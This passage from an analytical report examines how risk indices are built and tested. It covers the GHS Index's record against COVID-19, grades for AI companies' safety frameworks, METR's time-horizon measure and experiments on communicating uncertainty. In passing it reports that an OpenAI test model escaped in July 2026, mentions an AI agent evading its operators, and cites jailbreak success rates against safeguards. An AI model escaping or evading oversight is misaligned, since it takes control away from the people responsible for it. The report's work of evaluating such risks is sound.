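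These advantages weaken when the components measure different things. If a model's safety from misuse rises from 50 to 70 while its safety from loss of control falls from 60 to 40, the average stays at 55. Governments watching only the average would miss both changes, which call for different responses. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders to make biological attacks harder, but screening would do nothing about an AI agent that evades its operators.

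Separate results can also keep units that people understand. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results of 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas without needing a common scale. It gives a 5.7% chance that one attempt gets past the chemical weapons safeguards on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, and a 1.4% chance for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Unlike a letter grade such as B-, these percentages let readers calculate the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts. If the attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have a 69% chance against Neon and a 25% chance against Astra.

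Seventeen benchmark results for each of dozens of models are too many for most people to take in, though, and a long list makes it easier to pick a favourable result. A reasonable compromise is to combine tests of the same danger and publish one score for each danger, side by side. Merging these scores into one would be justified if the publisher could convert them into a common unit such as expected deaths, but that requires probabilities that benchmarks do not provide. For readers who want only one figure, the publisher could give the lowest score and name the danger it refers to.

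## Preparedness rankings tested against what happened

Publishers rarely learn whether a composite index predicts anything, because the disasters it concerns are rare. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index is an exception because in October 2019 it ranked countries by their readiness for epidemics, and COVID-19 spread around the world within months. Its record matters here because AI companies now receive similar grades, which also rest largely on written plans.

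### The 2019 ranking

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit built the index with a panel of 21 experts. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on 34 indicators in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms and "risk environment". The last covers conditions that make a country vulnerable, such as ineffective government or poor infrastructure. They used only open sources, so a country got credit for what it or an international body had published.

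The United States ranked first with 83.5 points and Britain second with 77.9. Both were in the top band, "most prepared", although the ranking's makers warned that no country was fully prepared.

The IMF's *Metrics upended* (2021) compared the ranking with Covid-19 deaths. The United States had the highest toll in the world, at more than 700,000. Britain had recorded seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had said in March 2020 would be a "good outcome".

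The United States did badly even for its size. *Lessons learned and lessons missed* estimates excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times, for 40 industrialised countries in the first year of the pandemic. The United States had 44% of these deaths and about a third of the countries' combined population. Japan, New Zealand and Iceland, which ranked 21st, 35th and 58th on the index, had fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021 combined, according to *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*.

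### The first comparisons

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 OECD members on 15 May 2020. It ranked them on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered, then added up the four ranks to measure overall performance. The correlation between a country's preparedness rank and its performance rank was −0.41, so countries that looked better prepared tended to do worse. New Zealand performed best, and the Netherlands, third on the index, performed worst.

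| Country | GHS Index rank | Overall score | Detection score | Risk environment score | COVID-19 deaths per million by 15 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 98.2 | 78.2 | 260 |
| Britain | 2 | 77.9 | 87.3 | 74.7 | 495 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 75.6 | 86.0 | 81.7 | 326 |
| Australia | 4 | 75.5 | 97.3 | 79.4 | 4 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 92.1 | 74.1 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 77.2 | 4 |
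| Iceland | 58 | 46.3 | 37.2 | 81.2 | 29 |

Some of these data were plainly wrong. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, and Britain's was 0.45%, probably because hardly anyone there was recording recoveries. But ranking the countries by deaths per million alone gives a correlation of −0.40, so the faulty recovery figures did not produce the result. The early date is a bigger weakness, because the epidemic had started earlier in some countries than in others and the comparison partly measured which countries were hit first.

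Other early studies found the same pattern. Aitken and colleagues (2020) described the index in their paper's title as "predictive of COVID-19 burden, but in the opposite direction". A later analysis in the *BMJ*, *Explaining covid-19 performance*, found that higher scores still went with higher death rates in October 2020, with a correlation of 0.35, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation in death rates between countries. This gave no good reason to think that preparing for a pandemic does harm, but it was an embarrassing result because people had expected higher scores to go with lower death rates.

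*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the GHS Index with a separate assessment of countries' health security. The two scores correlated at 0.82 with each other but only 0.31 and 0.37 with deaths per million, and higher scores again went with more deaths. The agreement between them is no reassurance, because two indices can agree closely by recording the same laboratories and plans, whether or not those save lives.

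A 2022 analysis in *The Lancet* by Bollyky and colleagues covered 177 countries, using data up to September 2021. Preparedness scores again explained little, but countries whose people trusted the government and one another tended to have lower infection rates. This suggests that the indices measured equipment and procedures but not whether people would cooperate.

### Uncounted deaths and older populations

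Countries that score well on the GHS Index tend to be good at counting deaths, which makes their COVID-19 outcomes look worse than those of other countries. In countries with weak testing and records, the true number of COVID-19 deaths was commonly 50 to 100 times the reported number. High-scoring countries also tend to be rich and have older populations, and age was the most important risk factor for dying of the disease.

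Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre. To allow for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died there if each age group had the same COVID-19 death rate as in the United States.

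Suppose COVID-19 kills 0.05% of people under 65 in the reference country and 1.5% of older people. At those rates, a young country of 10 million, with 1 million people over 65, would have 19,500 deaths. An old country of the same size, with 2.5 million over 65, would have 41,250. If each has 30,000 excess deaths, their death rates are identical, but the ratio of excess to expected deaths is 1.54 in the young country and 0.73 in the old one, which means the old country did better than its age structure would suggest.

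Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the GHS Index and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. After the adjustment, it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. The relationship also held after Ledesma and colleagues allowed for national income. They used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic, so its scores could have reflected the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

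Another study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, shows how much each correction mattered. Three hundred days after a country's first case, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a 3% higher reported death rate. After correcting for unreported deaths, it was associated with a 7% lower death rate. After correcting for age as well, it was associated with a 10% lower rate, though even that was only just distinguishable from no effect.

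The timing of the comparison mattered too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between preparedness and deaths per head was 0.52. By the end of 2020 it had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. Depending on the date chosen, a single test could therefore have linked better preparedness to more deaths, shown no relationship, or linked it to fewer deaths.

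### How far the defence succeeds

Ledesma and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other estimates of excess deaths, from the World Health Organization (WHO) and *The Economist*, and the relationship disappeared.

| Source of excess deaths | Change in the death ratio for 5 more points on the GHS Index, allowing for income | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
| WHO | 0.07 | −0.05 to 0.12 |
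| *The Economist* | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.08 |

The three sources disagree most about countries with low scores, where IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of these countries do not register deaths reliably, so all three groups estimate deaths with statistical models based on other facts about the country. If those facts are linked to preparedness, a model could create part of the relationship the test is meant to find. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too much on reported deaths, and cite a survey in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. The survey supports making large corrections, but it doesn't establish that IHME's are the right size.

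Three of the study's eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped make the index. They deserve credit for publishing the results that went against them. But their conclusion that the study "confirms" the value of preparedness is too strong, because the finding depends on which of three estimates one believes.

The evidence undermines the original claim that better-prepared countries did worse. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed most published tests largely because of misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier epidemics in the countries with high scores. Whether better-prepared countries did better is still an open question.

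The risk environment category was the only one in the index still linked to fewer deaths with all three estimates. Its correlation with the adjusted death ratio was −0.59. Within that category, a single measure of government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for 36% of the differences between countries, compared with 15% for the whole index. The score for running emergency response operations had a correlation of −0.03.

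An index with dozens of indicators predicted deaths less well than one of its own components, which has little to do with pandemics in particular. An effective government probably helps in any emergency. The United States ranked only 19th for risk environment in 2019, but its high scores in other categories made up for it.

### Capacity that nobody used

The American detection score of 98.2 may have been accurate, but a capacity score is a poor guide to whether leaders will use that capacity. The United States had excellent laboratories, yet Ledesma and colleagues note that official rules at first kept it from rolling out tests quickly, and that individual states followed different strategies. New Zealand ranked only 107th for detection, but its government acted early and people largely supported the measures.

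Abbey and colleagues recommended that the index take account of leadership, which is sensible but hard to do in advance. Observers tend to call leaders decisive after they have succeeded, so a leadership score compiled in 2021 would fit the outcomes of 2020 very well but might predict nothing about the next pandemic. Leaders also change at elections, so a leadership score can go out of date faster than a score for laboratories.

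Geography was another gap in the index. Of the seven countries and territories with fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021, six were islands or groups of islands, and the seventh was Mongolia. A virus is easier to keep out of a place with few ways in. *Explaining covid-19 performance* lists limited attention to globalisation and geography among ten possible reasons for the index's failure.

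Ledesma and colleagues reply that the index is an inventory of resources and plans, not a forecast. It is reasonable to use it that way, since a health minister who learns that the country has no plan for distributing medicines can write one, however well or badly the scores correlate with deaths. But when a ranking labels countries "most prepared", people will tend to expect good results from those at the top. And if the index's defenders dismiss poor correlations because it is only an inventory, they can't cite good correlations as evidence that it predicts outcomes.

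### The 2008 financial crisis

Economists had faced the same problem a decade earlier, after the 2008 financial crisis, when Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel asked which earlier figures could have predicted which countries would suffer most. They examined more than 60 possible predictors, including house prices, foreign debts, currency reserves and bank regulation, across 107 countries. They measured the damage by combining changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates.

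Few of the candidate indicators predicted the damage, even though the economists chose them with hindsight. If none of 60 indicators had any real connection to the crisis, about three would still pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. An index built from only those three would explain 2008 well and fail in the next crisis. Because they knew that a crisis had happened, Rose and Spiegel also had an easier task than a real early-warning system, which would have to predict when one was coming as well as whom it would hurt.

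### Grades for AI companies

Like the GHS Index, the AI Safety Index mostly scores what organisations have published. Its summer 2026 edition divides its indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Safety frameworks are company policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. Existential safety covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

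The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded the companies in the domains they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (an A is 4.0 and a B is 3.0), averaged them within each domain and then averaged the six domains. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

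| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences in score and hide others. Anthropic got a C+ because its score of 2.66 fell just short of the 2.7 needed for a B−. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is so close to the boundary between C and C+ that the institute's report gives it a C in one place and a C+ in another.

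The current harms domain is the closest the index comes to measuring outcomes. It covers models' results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use, so it allows a rough test of whether better frameworks go with less harm. Across all nine companies, they do, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, mainly because the same three companies lead on both. Among the other six, the correlation is close to zero. For example, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not published frameworks, got better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI, which have.

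Six companies are too few to show that frameworks are useless. The reviewers' general opinion of a company may also have influenced its grades in both domains, which would inflate the correlation across all nine.

### Twelve safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks themselves in more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, it published the relevant quotations, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

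Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, triple the median.

| Area | Median score | Score from adopting every best current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
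| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The 54% figure is useful against the objection that the standard is unrealistic, because at least one company has already made each of the commitments behind it. Governance has the most room for improvement, perhaps because companies can copy established practice from other industries. For example, the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. But companies could not fix every weakness by copying each other, since none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

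These percentages measure how closely a document matches an ideal, not how much risk a company has removed. A company whose score rose from 18% to 54% would not be three times as safe, and it could raise its score that much by rewriting a policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that companies may not do what they have committed to in writing. Nobody knows which of the 65 practices would prevent an AI disaster, just as nobody knew in 2019 which of the 34 indicators would matter in a pandemic.

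The study and the AI Safety Index both rank Anthropic first, but their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is right. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators, and evidence SaferAI had collected, for the index's safety frameworks domain, though its reviewers did their own grading. As with the two health indices, the agreement may show only that both projects looked at the same documents.

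### Whether documents predict conduct

The AI Safety Index contains some of the best evidence that a company's written pledges are a poor guide to what it will do. The Future of Life Institute reports that the four companies with the highest overall scores, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic has the best grade for its framework, but one reviewer thought its retreat had undermined such frameworks throughout the industry.

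Someone who had used those pledges to predict how the four companies would act under competitive pressure would have been wrong about all of them. This does not mean that companies with frameworks behave worse, since a company that never promised to pause cannot break that promise. Outsiders noticed the retreat only because the earlier versions of the frameworks were public.

Many commitments are also so vague that it would be hard to tell whether a company had broken them. Stelling and colleagues found that important steps, including pausing development, were qualified by phrases such as "may consider", and that it was often unclear who would make the final decision. At OpenAI, leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group, so the group's expertise may go unused when it is needed, as the capacity of American laboratories did in early 2020.

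Whistleblowing policies also differed from what companies did. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies either.

Governments do not always act on their policy documents either. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found evidence that governments were implementing their AI policies in only 55% of the cases where a policy was in force. An index that only counted policies would have scored the other 45% just as highly.

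California's law may make companies' documents more reliable, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out, however, that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer or vaguer ones.

### What outcome could validate the grades

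As with AIRO's forecasts, waiting for a catastrophe would not be a useful test of these rankings, but smaller incidents are more common. An OpenAI test model escaped in July 2026, weeks after the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence. The index had just named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment. This resembles the United States' first place in the GHS Index, but a weaker developer's model might not have been able to escape, and a more secretive developer might never have detected or disclosed an escape.

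Any test based on reported incidents would repeat the mistake of the first COVID-19 comparisons. Suppose Company A has 100 million users and 200 serious incidents a year, and it detects and reports 120 of them because its monitoring is good. Company B has 10 million users and 60 incidents, of which it detects and reports 6. By reported incidents, A looks 20 times as bad as B, or twice as bad per user. But A's actual rate is two incidents per million users, a third of B's rate of six. A fair test would need to correct for both use and detection.

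Attacks by independent testers avoid the reporting problem. If the same testers spent the same amount of time trying to break each company's safeguards, the Future of Life Institute could compare the success rates across companies and check whether its grades had predicted them. This would test protection against misuse but not, for example, whether managers would delay a profitable release.

The best available outcome for testing company grades is probably whether companies keep their promises. Nine companies are too few for a simple comparison, since a correlation between nine grades and nine outcomes would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. With 183 countries, the threshold was 0.15. But each company makes many promises, so an auditor who checked 40 dated commitments from each, such as completing outside tests before staff begin using a model widely, would have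 360 results. The auditor would have to choose the commitments before knowing the results, and record how demanding each one was, because a company that promised almost nothing would otherwise get a perfect record.

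## Showing how uncertain a number is

An auditor who checked 360 promises by AI companies might find that the companies had kept 80% of them, and might publish that figure with an interval (a range of plausible values) of 76% to 84%. The interval covers only a small part of what the auditor doesn't know, although it appears to cover all of it.

Sampling error arises because the auditor checked these 360 promises and not others. It shrinks as the sample grows, so 10,000 promises would give an interval of about 79% to 81%. Disagreement arises when competent people draw different conclusions from the same evidence. For example, a stricter auditor who counted vague promises as broken might get 65%. The measure itself is also in doubt, because companies could keep every promise and still build dangerous models.

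Most published intervals cover only sampling error, because statisticians can calculate it from the data alone. A larger sample would narrow the auditor's interval, but it would not settle the disagreement between the two auditors or help show whether promises matter.

A publisher can show some of the disagreement by asking several people or running several models, as Britain did with its ranges for R, and as AIRO does with its four forecasts. A wider interval usually can't express doubt about the measure itself, so the publisher has to explain that doubt in words.

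### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, the evaluation group that assessed Anthropic's research speed-up, developed the measure. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's chart of these horizons helped spur the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, so it matters how well people understand the chart.

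METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It paid professionals to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task, and averaged the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid human times and used an expert's value instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each AI model then attempts each task six times, and that METR fits a curve to the results:

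ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is the human time in minutes, *a* reflects the model's ability, and *b* determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = a / b. A model with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6 has a 50% time horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. For a success rate of 80%, the left side is 1.39, and the horizon falls to 26 minutes.

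METR uses bootstrapping to get an interval. A program draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, so that some tasks repeat and others are left out, and calculates the horizon again. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa wrote in a note for METR (2026) on the method's limitations that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

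### What METR's interval leaves out

Bootstrapping shows how much the answer depends on which tasks METR happened to include, but not how much it would change if METR had chosen a different curve or mismeasured the human times. In March, METR (2026) estimated the effect of the choice of curve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, examined the human times.

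| Source of uncertainty | Possible effect | In METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | For recent models, lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100% | No |
| Few human attempts per task | Widens the interval by 14% | No |
| Ignoring failed human attempts | Counting them raises horizons by 28–47% | No |
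| Human times that are all too long or too short | A factor of 2.3 either way | No |
| Kind of work | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight | No |

The trend in METR's chart is much more reliable than any single horizon. If every human time were 2.3 times too long, every horizon would also be 2.3 times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation.

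Most of the longest tasks have estimated rather than measured human times. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that if those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. METR also corrected a calculation mistake in March 2026, another kind of error that no interval includes.

METR partly tested its intervals in January 2026 by re-estimating the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The new estimates generally fell inside the old intervals, which is encouraging, but the two sets of estimates were not independent because the larger task set built on the old one.

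Nguyen and Fithian questioned the measure itself. They let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, instead of assuming a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Their curve was better than the standard one at predicting results on tasks not used to fit it. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that a doubling does not always represent the same gain in ability.

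### When models outgrow the tasks

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that the model could already do most of METR's tasks. Locating a model's limit takes plenty of tasks both easier and harder than that limit, and METR had few very long ones.

If a model solves 5 out of 10 long tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If it solves all 10, the results put a lower limit on its ability but no upper limit. None of METR's tasks was over 30 hours long, so the upper end of 66 hours came from extending the curve past the longest task. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

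The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap between about 5 and 20 hours, but this is weak evidence that the newer model is no better. Both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise both estimates. Kwa notes that comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the separate intervals suggest. METR could help readers by publishing an interval for the difference between two models. Even so, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measure fails to separate models with obvious differences in ability, though it otherwise considers the measure valuable.

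In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers both the models' progress and the growing difficulty of measuring it. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had progressed from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

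These additions change both the kind and the size of the uncertainty. A program can check whether code works, but people have to judge whether an evaluation is useful, and they may disagree. More tasks would reduce sampling error but wouldn't resolve that disagreement. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

### How people misread the chart

A model's "time horizon" measures how difficult a task it can manage, in units of human labour. According to METR's page, the two hours in a two-hour horizon are the human's time, and AI models are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The term is easy to misread as the length of time a model can work alone.

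Such a model succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that sees the model succeed once at a two-hour task might therefore find it very reliable for that task, while another company finds it useless for a different two-hour task.

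METR also warns against concluding that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do an employee's daily work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and its human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. The horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for many jobs. Kwa points out that some tasks are worth handing to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each length to measure a horizon at 99%.

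The gap between test results and performance at real work can be much larger than any published uncertainty interval. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These differences show how far off a reader could be in applying a horizon from tidy software tasks to ordinary research. METR's original measurements were not necessarily wrong by those factors, because Naam used extrapolated horizons and the companies used different tasks.

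The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar limitation. Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two with the highest index scores. Adding benchmarks could make the index scores more precise without making them a better measure of office work.

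### Whether ranges reduce trust

Publishers often leave out ranges because they fear people will stop trusting the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) is the most thorough test of this fear, with five experiments involving 5,780 people.

In one experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a numerical range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence stating that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 without mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the drop with the sentence was too large to put down to chance.

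The table combines results from the four online experiments. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a live article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions, those who saw the range considered the figure slightly more uncertain (by 0.19 standard deviations), but their trust in it and in the statisticians did not measurably differ. The word "estimated" had no clear effect on any of these measures, so publishers should not rely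 on it to convey uncertainty.

Some of the results on trust conflict. The verbal statement reduced trust in the source in the first experiment but not in the second. In the third, writing the uncertainty as "±99,000" reduced trust in the number, while a range with the same limits did not. In the fourth, which used a national sample and migration figures, neither format reduced trust in the number. People who disliked immigration trusted the migration figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as other people.

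*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the source, while vague statements of uncertainty could lower both, depending on the country and the subject. Together, the experiments give publishers little reason to leave out a range.

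The experiments provide less evidence about whether people understand the range. If unemployment fell by an estimated 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, readers should rely less on the 116,000, so unchanged trust is not obviously a success. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. People seemed to notice the range without taking in its width, which is a problem for AI forecasts because their ranges are often very wide. Official unemployment figures also have a long record, and a range may reduce trust more when the number comes from an unfamiliar AI forecaster.

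### Several forecasts at once

Publishers can show how much forecasts disagree by drawing each one separately. In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) showed 2,549 people the same mortality data in 34 different ways. Charts with six or more forecasts raised people's estimates of their risk more than the other displays of uncertainty did. Charts of total deaths so far, which can only go up, consistently made people feel at greater risk, while charts of weekly deaths had mixed effects.

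In a separate set of experiments, *Multiple Forecast Visualizations* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) found that trust rose with the number of forecasts shown, then levelled off at between six and nine. People also had high trust in a simple chart with one 95% interval, but those who saw it were the most likely to predict a trend that did not match what happened. Trust hardly fell when the interval's label was 50% or 25% instead.

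A single interval may preserve readers' trust but leave them with a poor grasp of what could happen. Showing several forecasts reveals the disagreement between them but may also make the danger seem greater. No chart avoids this trade-off, so a publisher should at least keep the same design from one update to the next. Otherwise, a new chart could change how worried readers feel even though the forecasts have not changed.

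### Win probabilities and hurricane cones

People can also misunderstand which quantity a number refers to. If a candidate is expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of winning is 84%. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) found in experiments that Americans were more certain of the result when they saw a win probability than when they saw the equivalent vote share, and that some confused the two. Someone who mistakes the 84% for a vote share will expect a landslide in a close race. Similarly, a reader might mistake AIRO's 6% for the share of people who would die, when it is the chance of an event that kills at least 10% of people.

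The American hurricane forecast cone shows where the centre of a storm may go. Forecasters have traditionally sized it so that about two thirds of their past errors would fall inside, so the centre leaves the cone fairly often. Dangerous wind and water also reach well beyond the centre. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) studied the 2004 season in Florida and found that many people misread the cone. Some focused on the line down the middle, although Hurricane Charley came ashore well away from that line, but still inside the cone. Others treat the cone's edge as the edge of the danger, or think the storm itself is growing because the cone widens.

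A chart of AI risk to 2050 would probably show an uncertainty band that widens over time, because forecasts get less certain the further ahead they look. Some readers would mistake the widening band for growing danger, even if the central estimate stayed level.

### What a score does not represent

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the EuroSafeAI dashboard freely, then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 to "I understand what the displayed score represents", but only ten gave a 4 or 5 to understanding what the score does *not* represent. Twelve said they could distinguish missing measurements from poor performance, and twelve said the dashboard made clear that one score is not enough to call a company safe.

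The team recruited people who were easy to reach, so the proportions may be quite different among the public. Within this group, the gap between 20 and 10 is unlikely to be due to chance, because at least ten people were confident of only the first statement and at most one was confident of only the second. But the survey measured only what people thought they understood. Some of the 20 may have been wrong about the score's meaning, and those who admitted not knowing its limits may have been the more careful readers.

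The result still fits the history of METR's chart. People could easily read a number of hours from it, but they often missed that the number applied only to certain tasks.

### A display for a small probability

The draft display below uses invented figures for a forecast like AIRO's. Four forecasters previously answered 1, 3, 5 and 12 in 1,000. The one who answered 3 then left, and the replacement answered 5.

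| **Chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030** | **About 5 in 1,000** |
|---|---|
| What we count | An event caused by AI that kills at least 10% of all people |
| Range | Our four forecasters' answers run from 1 to 12 in 1,000. The true chance could be outside this range. |
| Date | Forecasts from 1 December 2026. Next update: 8 December. |
| Change | Up from 4 in 1,000 last week, because we replaced one forecaster. The other three did not change their answers. |
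| Not covered | Disasters that kill fewer people, and anything after 2030. No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so we cannot check whether forecasts like these are accurate. |

The display gives a central figure with a numerical range, the format that reduced trust least in the experiments. It also labels the range as disagreement between forecasters, since readers might otherwise take it for a 95% interval. All the probabilities are out of 1,000, which makes them easier to compare than figures such as 1 in 200 and 1 in 250. The central figure is rounded because a decimal place would suggest more precision than the forecasters have.

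There is no graph because its scale would largely determine how large the risk looks. A risk of 5 in 1,000 (0.5%) would be almost invisible on an axis from 0 to 100% but would reach halfway up an axis from 0 to 1%.

The publisher should test the display by asking people questions with right answers, rather than asking whether they understand it. The questions could include whether the true chance could be 20 in 1,000, whether the three remaining forecasters became more worried this week, and whether an AI-caused disaster that killed a million people would count. The publisher could show the full display to 500 randomly chosen people and a version without the last row to another 500. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second answered the last question correctly, the row would have raised the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16.

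## How indicators are gamed and what makes it harder

Displaying an indicator clearly helps little if someone has manipulated the number. A party games an indicator when it changes the reading to gain a reward, without a matching change in the underlying danger.

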